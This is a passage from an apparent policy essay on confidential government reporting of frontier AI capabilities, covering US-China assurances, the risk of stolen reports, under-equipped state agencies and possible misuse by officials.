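Monthly assurances would matter most, and be hardest to give, if an American company passed the agreed level. Telling Beijing would then give the Chinese government a reason to steal the model or sabotage its successor, but stopping the assurances would also reveal that the level had been passed. Officials would have to decide before the first exchange whether they were willing to accept that risk.

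### Leaks, small agencies and misuse

Confidential reports can be stolen from the government that collects them. In January 2024 hackers got into an online system where American chemical plants filed security information with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body responsible for protecting such systems. The agency found no evidence that they had taken anything, but warned the companies that their security plans might have been exposed. If spies stole capability reports, foreign rivals would learn everything that publication would have told them, without the public learning any of it. Governments can limit the damage by collecting results but not methods, since officials rarely need the methods.

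Some of the agencies may not understand what they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's new office will be housed with bank and insurance regulators. Their staff would also have to compare tiers that mean different things at different companies. The offices could hire specialists, but they would have to compete with companies that pay far more. It would probably be cheaper for every developer to report in the same terms to a body that already tests frontier models, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could then advise the states.

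Officials could also misuse what they learn. A president who discovered that one company had a large lead could press it for exclusive access, and another official could tip off a favoured competitor or an investor. Sending the same report to legislators from every major party, as Forethought recommends, would make such misuse harder, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.
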